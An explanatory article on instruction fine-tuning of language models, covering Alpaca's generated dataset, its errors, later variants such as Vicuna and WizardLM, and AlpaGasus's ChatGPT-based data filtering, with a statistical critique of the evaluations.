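# Fine-tuning language models on small instruction datasets: Alpaca, AlpaGasus and the tests of their efficiency claims

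## What is supervised fine-tuning on instructions?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions is a training step that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. Developers take a model already trained on a very large text collection and train it further on a far smaller set of example requests, each paired with the answer they want. The models behind chat assistants usually go through this step. Research into how small the example set can be, and who or what should write the answers, picked up in March 2023, when *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, described an instruction-following model that cost under $600 to make.

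### From continuing text to answering

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in large collections of text. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. During this training, called pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pre-training handles requests like any other text, so an answer is only one of the plausible ways the model might continue a request.

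*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments instead of a story, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. Writing exercises on the web often come in lists, so more assignments were a plausible continuation. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage.

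Base models sometimes answer requests. Ouyang and colleagues picked their prompts to illustrate the problem, and report that GPT-3 answered another of them, a question about a piece of code, roughly half the time. Users can also make an answer more likely with a few-shot prompt, which places solved examples before the request so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. After fine-tuning, the model tends to answer without these examples.

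### The training examples and the loss

SFT trains a model on instruction-response pairs. Each pair contains a request, sometimes with an input text to work on, and the answer the model should learn to give. *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the lengths of model responses, reproduces a pair from a cleaned version of the Alpaca data. The instruction is "Explain why the following fraction is equivalent to 1/4", the input is "4/16", and the output is a short explanation. Before training, software joins the instruction and the input into a single prompt and appends the response.

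Training then proceeds much as in pre-training, with the pair in place of a web page. The model receives the prompt and predicts the first response token. It next receives the prompt plus the correct first token, whatever it predicted, and predicts the second, and so on to the end. The loss is a number that measures how far these predictions fell short. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional version as the average negative log-probability of the response tokens. For a prompt x and a response of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ, it is

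L = −(1/n) × [log P(r₁ | x) + log P(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

Here P(r₂ | x, r₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second response token given the prompt and the first response token. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss from a token grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

Suppose the instruction is "Name the capital of France" and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the text. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the loss before and after some training might look like this:

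| Response token | Probability before | −log | Probability after | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end marker | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.77 | | 0.34 |

At first the model assigns "Paris" a probability of only a quarter, because another quiz question would also be a natural continuation. Training raises the probability of the answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Far Can Camels Go?* that the end marker's purpose is to stop the response when the finished model generates it. Over a whole dataset, Chatterjee and colleagues divide the summed loss by the total number of response tokens, so a 300-token answer counts a hundred times as much as a three-token one.

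How strongly the examples change the model depends on the learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, and the number of epochs, or full passes through the training set. Chatterjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for four of their five models. They trained for more epochs on smaller sets, with one epoch on 150,000 pairs, two on 52,000 and five on 1,000. Ouyang and colleagues trained for up to 16 epochs. Their models' loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first epoch, but human raters preferred the models trained for longer, so loss is an imperfect measure of answer quality.

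The formula has no term for the prompt's tokens. The model still reads them but is not penalised for failing to predict them, a practice called prompt masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for it. The model should learn to respond rather than to predict what a user will ask, and computing the loss on the prompt wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

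The evidence for masking is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, included the instruction tokens in the loss and found that this helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. They attribute the gain to less overfitting: the model fits the training answers less closely and handles new requests better. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, repeated the Alpaca training with ten different weights on the prompt tokens. The weight had a significant effect only on a version of the data with short answers, not on the original, where answers are about three times as long as the prompts.

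Chatterjee and colleagues criticize the convention more strongly. They trained 525 models, and full masking did not give the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. But they picked the best of 35 weightings using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain, so that figure probably overstates what a developer would gain by choosing a weighting in advance.

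### Earlier routes to instruction following

One early approach reused existing datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the result. They tested the new model, FLAN, only on types of task excluded from its training. Without any solved examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same kind of training lowered scores on unseen tasks.

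OpenAI instead started with prompts its customers had written. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers they wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that the reward model scored its outputs higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data in 78% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, which are more common in academic datasets, made up about 18% of customers'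 use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

OpenAI needed much less computing for fine-tuning than for pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning of its largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning version took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Only a group that already has a strong base model and can pay people to write and rank answers can benefit from this difference.

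Taori and colleagues name a strong pre-trained model and high-quality instruction data as the two obstacles on an academic budget, and university groups generally lacked both. For FLAN, fine-tuning alone took about 60 hours on a 128-core TPU, Google's specialised AI hardware. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour and spent $3,000 on preference judgments for 10,000 instructions. Writing an answer takes longer than picking the better of two, so 10,000 human demonstrations would have cost more. Meta removed the first obstacle in early 2023 by releasing LLaMA, a family of base models, and the Alpaca group got around the second by having a commercial model write the examples.

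Pre-training uses far more text than instruction fine-tuning. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, pre-trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 1.0 trillion tokens, about 230,000 times as many as the 52,000-example Alpaca set contains. Huerta-Enochian and Ko count 4,376,482 tokens in that set, with an average per example of 13.4 in the instruction, 6.3 in the input and 64.5 in the response. Pre-training processed 4 million tokens per parameter update, so the entire Alpaca set would have filled little more than one of roughly 250,000 updates. Fine-tuning uses much less text per update, and at 64 examples per update, one epoch takes about 800 updates.

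*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two stages change a model by the same basic process, and that the critical difference is the scale of the data. The paper compares base and fine-tuned versions of several models and finds that parameters changed most in the final layers, which are closest to the output.

### How researchers measure the result

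Ability benchmarks pose questions with right answers, which a program can check. Three of them recur in studies of small instruction sets:

- MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and mainly tests factual knowledge.
- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems and tests reasoning with numbers.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions that match a written description and pass a set of tests.

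Before any instruction training, LLaMA 7B solved 11.0% of GSM8K and 10.5% of HumanEval on the first attempt, according to Touvron and colleagues.

Benchmarks of this kind miss much of what people want from an assistant. A request for a travel blog post, for example, has no single right answer to check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that MMLU cannot effectively distinguish chat models from the base models they are built on, although users strongly prefer the chat models.

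Researchers therefore also use pairwise preference, in which a judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed reference model, so 50% means the two models are on par. Dubois and colleagues assembled 805 test instructions from five public sets and used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as the reference. Human raters gave plain LLaMA 7B a win rate of 6.5%, and 44.3% after SFT on 10,000 of the Alpaca examples.

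Such an evaluation by people cost $242 per model, which is one reason many studies use an LLM judge instead. This is a language model that is given the question and both answers and told to name the better one or declare a tie. A judge can also grade a single answer, for example from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Dubois and colleagues found lower rates, but their LLM judges also came close to human agreement. The pool of judges matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another person matched it 66% of the time. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the models and $300 with people. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so agreement at the human level is a modest standard on prompts like these. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*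 (2026) still treats human preference as an important reference for validating automated judges, which have their own biases, including one towards longer answers.

The two kinds of measurement can rank the same models in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on various instruction sets and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. With 100,000 examples from a later FLAN collection, the model scored 50.6 on MMLU, up from 42.3 for the base model, but its win rate was 3.2%. With about 35,000 examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by people, it scored 43.3 on MMLU but had a win rate of 58.1%.

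## How was Alpaca made, and what did it show?

Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B that a Stanford group fine-tuned on 52,002 instruction-response pairs and released on 13 March 2023. The group generated the pairs with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, using a procedure adapted from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-3 generated its own training examples.

### How Self-Instruct generates examples

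People who write instruction data by hand have to think of varied tasks and also know how to solve them. Self-Instruct leaves most of this work to a language model. Wang and colleagues and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote only 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example of the task carried out. These formed the initial pool, which a program then enlarged by repeating four steps:

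1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, usually six human-written ones and two from earlier rounds, and puts them in a numbered list under the words "Come up with a series of tasks". The list breaks off at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues it with new tasks.
2. The program asks GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is a promotion. The prompt includes 31 solved examples of this decision.
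3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it writes the possible answers first and then an input to match each of them.
4. The program discards invalid and repetitive material and adds the remaining instructions to the pool.

The first step suits a base model because the model only has to continue a list. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write the answer before the input, because it otherwise tended to write inputs that all had the same answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

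To keep the pool varied, the program accepts a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has c words and the texts have m and n words, the score is usually 2c/(m + n). Suppose the pool contains only "Write a poem about the sea". The program would reject "Write a short poem about the sea", which shares six words with it in order and scores 12/13, or 0.92. It would accept "Compose some verses on the ocean", which asks for the same thing but shares only "the" and scores 0.17. The filter can therefore miss repeated tasks that are worded differently.

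The program uses simpler rules to drop instructions that mention images or graphs, which a text model cannot handle. It also uses them to drop answers that merely repeat the input and examples that give different answers to the same input.

### What GPT-3 learned from its own examples

Wang and colleagues ran this procedure with the largest GPT-3 base model. They obtained 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on all of this data cost another $338.

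Many of the examples had errors. One of the researchers checked 200 at random and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. In 54% of the examples, the instruction, input and answer were all valid. In one faulty example, the answer to "What is your salary?" is a few lines of Python code. Wang and colleagues argue that most faulty examples still have the right format or are partly correct, so they can help a model learn to follow instructions.

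They tested the fine-tuned model on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language research tasks, using ROUGE-L to compare its answers with reference answers:

| Model | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on existing datasets rewritten as instructions | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own examples | 39.9 |
| text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model | 40.8 |

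The gain of 33 points partly reflects a change of format. Plain GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop after answering. ROUGE-L gives a correct answer a low score if there is a lot of extra text around it. The comparison with text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, is more informative. The fine-tuned GPT-3 came within a point of that model using 175 human-written tasks.

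The second test used 252 new prompts based on what people might want from an assistant, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of the researchers who wrote the prompts graded the answers on a four-level scale, without knowing which model produced each one. If the top two grades count as acceptable, the fine-tuned GPT-3 was 5% behind text-davinci-001. The Stanford group later used the same 252 prompts to evaluate Alpaca.

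Wang and colleagues had already tested how much data such a model needs. They trained GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, and its grades almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. On the research tasks, the gains levelled off after only hundreds of instructions. In another experiment, they had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers to all the generated tasks. GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better than GPT-3 trained on the originals.

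### What the Stanford group changed

In Self-Instruct, a model learned from data it had written itself. Taori and colleagues instead trained LLaMA on responses written by a stronger model, text-davinci-003, which is called the teacher model. Alpaca is therefore a case of imitation, in which a model is fine-tuned on a teacher's text outputs and learns to copy the teacher's behaviour.

The group started from the same 175 seed tasks but made several changes to the rest of the procedure, according to Stanford's GitHub repository for the project. Text-davinci-003 could already follow instructions, so the group wrote a new prompt that stated explicitly what the generated tasks should be like. They used it to generate 20 instructions at a time, which made each task much cheaper because OpenAI charged by the token and the 20 tasks shared one long prompt. The group also stopped treating classification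 tasks separately and generated only one example per instruction, compared with an average of about 1.6 in the Self-Instruct data.

The dataset cost less than $500, or under a cent per example. *MoDS* (2023), a later study that selects training data from this set, gives the exact count as 52,002 examples. No two instructions are identical, and around 40% of the examples have a separate input. The 21.7-megabyte file is small enough to load and search in a web browser, and the software developer Simon Willison showed readers how to do this.

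According to the repository, the data are much more diverse than those from Self-Instruct. The group supports this claim with a plot of the verbs and objects in the instructions, which shows variety in wording and subject but not whether the answers are correct. The group did not report a correctness check like the one Wang and colleagues had made on 200 examples.

### Training LLaMA on the examples

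The template for the training prompts opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task", followed by an instruction to write a response that "appropriately completes the request". Labelled fields for the instruction, the input and the response come next. A second version omits the input field. In the public demo, the group used this version for every request and put the user's text in the instruction field.

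The training settings were as follows:

| Setting | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per update | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 512 |

Training the 7B model took about 1,200 updates, with three passes through 52,002 examples at 128 examples per update. The group did not test whether 128 was the best batch size.

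Memory was a bigger constraint than time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, by the repository's estimate. Each parameter takes 4 bytes, and training also stores a gradient and two running averages for each one, which multiplies the total by 4. A single A100, the Nvidia processor the group used, had 80 gigabytes. The group therefore divided the model among eight of them using Fully Sharded Data Parallel, a technique in which each processor stores only part of the parameters. Training took 3 hours and would have cost less than $100 on most cloud providers.

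That is 24 processor-hours. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a university group's announcement of a later chatbot, lists 82,000 for pre-training LLaMA 7B, about 3,400 times as many. Meta had paid for the pre-training, so the price of under $600 covers only the generated data and the final training run.

### What a score of 90 to 89 can show

In a blind test, five students from the group compared Alpaca's answers to the Self-Instruct prompts with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues were "quite surprised" by this result, given the small model and the modest amount of data.

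With 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's share of the wins was p = 90/179, or 50.3%. The standard error, which measures how far such a share would typically vary by chance from one set of prompts to another, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.503 × 0.497/179) ≈ 0.037

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 43% to 58%. The result is good evidence against a large gap, such as text-davinci-003 winning 60% or more of the time. But it is compatible with a moderate advantage for either model, and the 44.3% win rate that Dubois and colleagues measured with 10,000 of the Alpaca examples is within the interval. Estimating the share to within two percentage points would take about 2,400 decided comparisons.

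The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. The judges had helped to build one of the two models, although the blind set-up limits how much this could have biased them. Taori and colleagues also do not explain how 252 prompts led to 179 decided comparisons, though ties may account for the difference. Another training run on the same data might have produced a somewhat better or worse model. The Stanford Hashimoto Group acknowledges in its *Alpaca Model Card* that it trained only one model of each size and so had no good sense of this variation.

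The prompts also limit what the comparison could show. Some request tips on staying calm during a class presentation or the pros and cons of remote working, which a model can answer well with fluent, general advice. Others are harder, such as translating a formula from first-order logic, but there is only one example per instruction, too few to measure any single skill. Each prompt is a single request, so the comparison did not test longer conversations. LMSYS found the set too easy to separate the best chatbots of March 2023, because they could all answer it effectively and people had trouble seeing the differences.

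The test prompts may also have suited Alpaca's training data, because the Self-Instruct group wrote both the prompts and the seed tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the ROUGE-L similarity between a seed instruction and the closest test instruction averaged 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the research benchmark. The test prompts were therefore more similar to the seed tasks than the research benchmark was, though far from copies of them.

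Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation "may be limited in scale and diversity". They also reported that hallucination (making false statements) seemed common in Alpaca, "even compared to text-davinci-003". In their example, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

Alpaca tied with its teacher, text-davinci-003, despite hallucinating more, so factual accuracy probably counted for little in the comparison. Perhaps few prompts depended on facts, or the judges missed some errors. The two models' answers were also similar in style. For instance, Alpaca's were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attribute to text-davinci-003's short answers. With length and tone so similar, a judge would have had to check the content closely to find a difference.

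The group restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms of use forbade developing competing models from its outputs, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. The demo had a filter for harmful content and watermarked its outputs with a statistical pattern that lets others detect machine-written text. The group later closed the demo because of hosting costs and the filter's shortcomings.

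### Errors in the data

Users soon found faults in the published examples. On 21 March 2023, eight days after the release, the engineer Gene Ruebsamen created AlpacaDataCleaned, a public project to correct them. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of software projects, lists 175 sets of changes from 11 contributors, including 119 sets by Ruebsamen. The volunteers corrected some examples by hand and others with rules that a program could apply to the whole file.

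*Donkii* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) studied flaws in the Alpaca data. One example asks for a summary of a New York Times article but gives only its web address. Text-davinci-003 could not open the page but produced a summary anyway. Another example asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The answer correctly gives the sum as 34, but gives 34 divided by 5 as 6.4 instead of 6.8. A third asks for ten fruits to be sorted into three categories but doesn't name the categories.

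To count the types of error, Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 examples from the original data that were missing from the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar example in the cleaned version. Three of them then decided whether one example in the pair was clearly better because the other contained an error. They kept only the cases on which all three agreed, and these yielded 146 faulty examples:

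| Type of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as placeholder text or an instruction repeated in the answer | 77 |
| Tasks that need images, web access or other tools | 29 |
| False facts or wrong arithmetic | 14 |
| Other incorrect answers | 13 |
| Missing or unclear information in the request | 13 |

Plainly wrong answers accounted for only 27 of the 146 problems counted. These counts do not give an error rate for Alpaca as a whole, because the sample consists of examples that the volunteers had changed or removed. A few of the faulty examples may also come from the cleaned version.

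Impossible requests may do more harm than noise does. When the teacher model answers a request that lacks the necessary information, the resulting request-and-answer pair trains the new model to make things up. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such pairs as errors for this reason, and argue that a model should ask for the missing information. They also found that errors in instruction data sometimes reappeared in the models trained on them. Such pairs could have caused some of Alpaca's hallucinations, although nobody has shown how many.

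Finding such errors automatically was difficult. The best method on the Alpaca data ranked examples by the average probability that a model assigned to the answer's tokens during training, assuming that faulty answers are harder to predict. It scored 55.4 on average precision, where 100 means every faulty example ranks above every sound one. A random order would score 45.1.

*CoachLM* (2023) also lists two approaches other than cleaning the data. AlpaGasus kept a subset that ChatGPT had rated highly, and Alpaca-PandaLM used the same data as Alpaca with better training settings.

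### New teachers, harder instructions and real conversations

Within weeks, other groups began varying the method. *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2023) replaced the teacher model with GPT-4. *WizardLM* (2023) made the instructions harder, and LMSYS trained Vicuna on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | Source of the requests | Source of the answers | Size of the training set |
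|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 pairs |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Alpaca's instructions | GPT-4 | 52,000 pairs |
| WizardLM | Instructions rewritten by a language model | A language model | 250,000 pairs |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | About 70,000 conversations |

*Large Multimodal Models* (2023), notes from a conference tutorial, describes Alpaca-GPT4, the simplest of these experiments. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 write new responses to the existing Alpaca instructions, producing 52,000 examples in English and Chinese, and fine-tuned LLaMA models on them. These models did better on new tasks than models trained on data from earlier teacher models. Since the instructions stayed the same, the difference most likely comes from the answers. Wang and colleagues had seen the same effect when they replaced GPT-3's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

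Instructions that a model invents from short examples tend to be simple. WizardLM addresses this with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites a starting set of instructions step by step into more complex ones. For example, "Name three rivers" might become "Name three rivers that each cross a border, and rank them by length." The training set mixes instructions from all stages, so it covers a range of difficulty. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) puts its size at 250,000.

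Human judges found that the evolved instructions made better training data than human-written ones, and on the most complex test prompts they preferred WizardLM's answers to ChatGPT's. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4, *WizardLM* reports that the model reached over 90% of ChatGPT's performance on 17 of 29 skills. But WizardLM was trained on almost five times as many examples as Alpaca, so a direct comparison of the two models cannot separate the effect of harder instructions from the effect of more examples.

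For Vicuna, LMSYS collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The requests came from real users, and many conversations had several turns. LMSYS adapted the Alpaca training code to calculate the loss on all the chatbot's replies in a conversation, and raised the maximum length from 512 tokens to 2,048. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. LMSYS kept the cost down by using spot instances, spare cloud machines that the provider rents out cheaply but can take back at any time.

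To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories and grade the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers above those of the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. LMSYS also announced that Vicuna had reached over 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on total scores of 638 for Vicuna and 693 for ChatGPT.

That percentage makes the gap look smaller than it was. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, and ChatGPT's as better on the other 55%. Alpaca scored 583 points to Vicuna's 704, or 83% of Vicuna's quality by the same measure, yet it lost nearly every comparison with Vicuna. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics answers.

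Vicuna's advantage over Alpaca is probably too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. LMSYS changed the source of the requests, the teacher and the length of the examples at the same time, and described its dataset as 40 times larger than Alpaca's. It released the model and the code but had no plans to release the conversations, so other researchers lacked the data they needed to test these changes separately.

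## How did AlpaGasus get a better model from 9,000 examples?

AlpaGasus is a version of Alpaca trained on about a sixth of the original data. Unlike WizardLM and Vicuna, it differs from Alpaca only in the choice of training examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate all 52,002 Alpaca examples, kept the 9,229 with the highest scores, and fine-tuned LLaMA on these with the original Alpaca settings. GPT-4 and human raters preferred the new model's answers to Alpaca's, and training the 7B version took 14 minutes instead of 80. However, the model trained on all the data scored higher on MMLU.

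### How the filter works

Chen and colleagues wanted a filter that needed no human work, unlike the volunteers' cleaning of the Alpaca data. For each example, a program sends ChatGPT the instruction, any input, and the response, and asks for a score from 0 to 5 followed by an explanation. The prompt has a blank for the quality to be rated, which the group filled with "accuracy" in the main experiments.

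If V is the full dataset and G(x) is the score ChatGPT gives to example x, the new training set is

S = {x ∈ V : G(x) ≥ τ}

where τ is a threshold. The group set it at 4.5 after looking at how the scores were distributed. ChatGPT scored in steps of half a point, so an example needed 4.5 or 5 to pass, and 17.75% of them did.

The paper's appendix reproduces some of the ratings:

| Instruction | Response | Score | ChatGPT's explanation | Result |
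|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "Bonne chance" into English | "Good luck." | 5.0 | Correct and accurate | Kept |
| List non-alcoholic drinks | 17 drinks, with milkshakes listed twice | 4.5 | Comprehensive, but with some duplicates | Kept |
| Compare commercial and investment banks | A paragraph on their customers and regulation | 4.0 | Mostly accurate, but could be more detailed | Rejected |
| Design a company logo | A placeholder meaning "no output" | 2.0 | No response to evaluate | Rejected |
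| Classify a banana as animal or vegetable | "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." | 2.0 | Wrongly classifies a banana as an animal | Rejected |

The filter was right to remove the logo example, which is useless for training. In the banana example, the response says clumsily that a banana is not an animal, but ChatGPT read it as saying the opposite. ChatGPT also listed iced coffee among the duplicates in the drinks example, although it appears only once. When the response to a request for a poster was "No output required", ChatGPT gave it 2.5, explaining that the score was halfway between a completely inaccurate response and a completely accurate one.

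Most of the rejected examples were more like the one about banks. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, about 39,000 examples passed, so roughly 30,000, more than half of the dataset, must have scored exactly 4.0. The appendix gives two Alpaca examples with this score, and ChatGPT's comments on both call for more detail but point to no specific error. The filter therefore removed many acceptable answers along with the faulty ones.

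### What GPT-4 preferred

The group tested the models on 730 prompts from four sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 218 from WizardLM, 180 from Koala (a Berkeley chatbot project) and 80 from Vicuna. For each prompt, GPT-4 scored two models' answers side by side, from 1 to 10, for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, such as favouring the one they read first. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge every pair of answers once in each order. AlpaGasus won a prompt if GPT-4 preferred its answer both times, or preferred it once and called a draw the other time. If GPT-4 preferred each model's answer once, the prompt counted as a tie, so a judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties.

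AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on all four test sets at both 7B and 13B, though by varying margins. The paper's results by question type add up to 41 or 42 wins and 24 or 25 losses for AlpaGasus on the 80 Vicuna prompts, depending on model size. On the WizardLM prompts, the 13B version won 76, tied 87 and lost 55. Two equally good models would produce a lead that large by chance about 7% of the time, so the WizardLM result is not conclusive by itself.

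This comparison also doesn't show why AlpaGasus did better. Both models went through their training data the same number of times, so the smaller set meant less training. At 7B, AlpaGasus received about 216 parameter updates and Alpaca about 1,200. If Alpaca had overfitted, training on any smaller subset might have helped. The group therefore fine-tuned a baseline model on 9,229 examples drawn at random from the same data. AlpaGasus beat this model too, at both sizes. The two models differed only in their training examples, so the result is evidence that the filter itself helped. The strength of that evidence depends partly on which examples happened to be drawn, and later studies tested random subsets more thoroughly.

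### Repeats with other data and models

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaMA 2, Meta's next family of base models, fine-tuning it on the same 9,229 examples. They also filtered Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, and Dolly, about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. In another run, they asked ChatGPT to rate the Alpaca responses for helpfulness instead of accuracy.

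| Filtered training set | Base model | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 9,229 examples | LLaMA 2 7B | All 52,002 | 296 | 214 | 220 |
| | | Random 9,229 | 296 | 206 | 228 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 13,721 examples | LLaMA 7B | All 52,002 | 255 | 224 | 251 |
| | | Random subset, same size | 286 | 226 | 218 |
| Dolly, 2,996 examples | LLaMA 13B | Full set | 309 | 184 | 237 |
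| | | Random subset, same size | 311 | 179 | 240 |
| Alpaca rated for helpfulness, about 2,000 examples | LLaMA 7B | Random subset, same size | 291 | 174 | 265 |

With 500 to 560 decided prompts in each row, a lead of less than about 45 could easily be chance. Five of the seven leads are larger than that. The filter also worked on Dolly, so its benefit is not limited to machine-written answers.

On Alpaca-GPT4, the model trained on the filtered set did no better overall than the one trained on the full set, with 255 wins and 251 losses. GPT-4's answers were probably better to begin with, so removing the worst of them would help less. Even so, ChatGPT gave a perfect score to only 11 of the 52,002 answers, and most got 4.0.

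Chen and colleagues report that the helpfulness filter beat its random baseline on each of the four test sets. But the margins were small, and the total of 291 to 265 is compatible with no difference. The model trained on the 2,000 examples it selected also beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on three of the four sets. Much of that success may not be due to the ratings, because 2,000 random examples gave a model of similar quality.

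The LLaMA 2 results suggest something similar. The filtered model beat the full-data model and the model trained on random examples by almost the same margin, so 9,229 random examples may have been enough to match all 52,002 in GPT-4's judgment. This inference is indirect because the paper does not compare the random-data and full-data models with each other.

The group also replaced ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the rater. Claude 2 gave only whole-number scores, which made the filter coarser, and about 8,000 examples passed. The resulting 7B model beat the full-data model on three of the four test sets and beat a random baseline of the same size.

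### Human raters

GPT-4's judgments might not match people's preferences, so the group also ran a human study. Three people compared answers from the 13B versions of AlpaGasus and Alpaca on 160 prompts, 40 from each set. For each prompt, they could mark one answer as significantly better or choose neither, and the majority vote decided the result. AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

If the two models were equally good, AlpaGasus would have a 50% chance of winning each of the 96 decided prompts. It would win 48 on average, with a standard deviation of √(96 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.9. It won 63, which is 15 (about 3.1 standard deviations) above that average. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for AlpaGasus's share of the decided prompts is about 56% to 75%.

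These numbers don't entirely match the paper's chart of results by test set, which adds up to 79 wins, 44 ties and 37 losses. Either set of totals is strong evidence that the raters preferred AlpaGasus.

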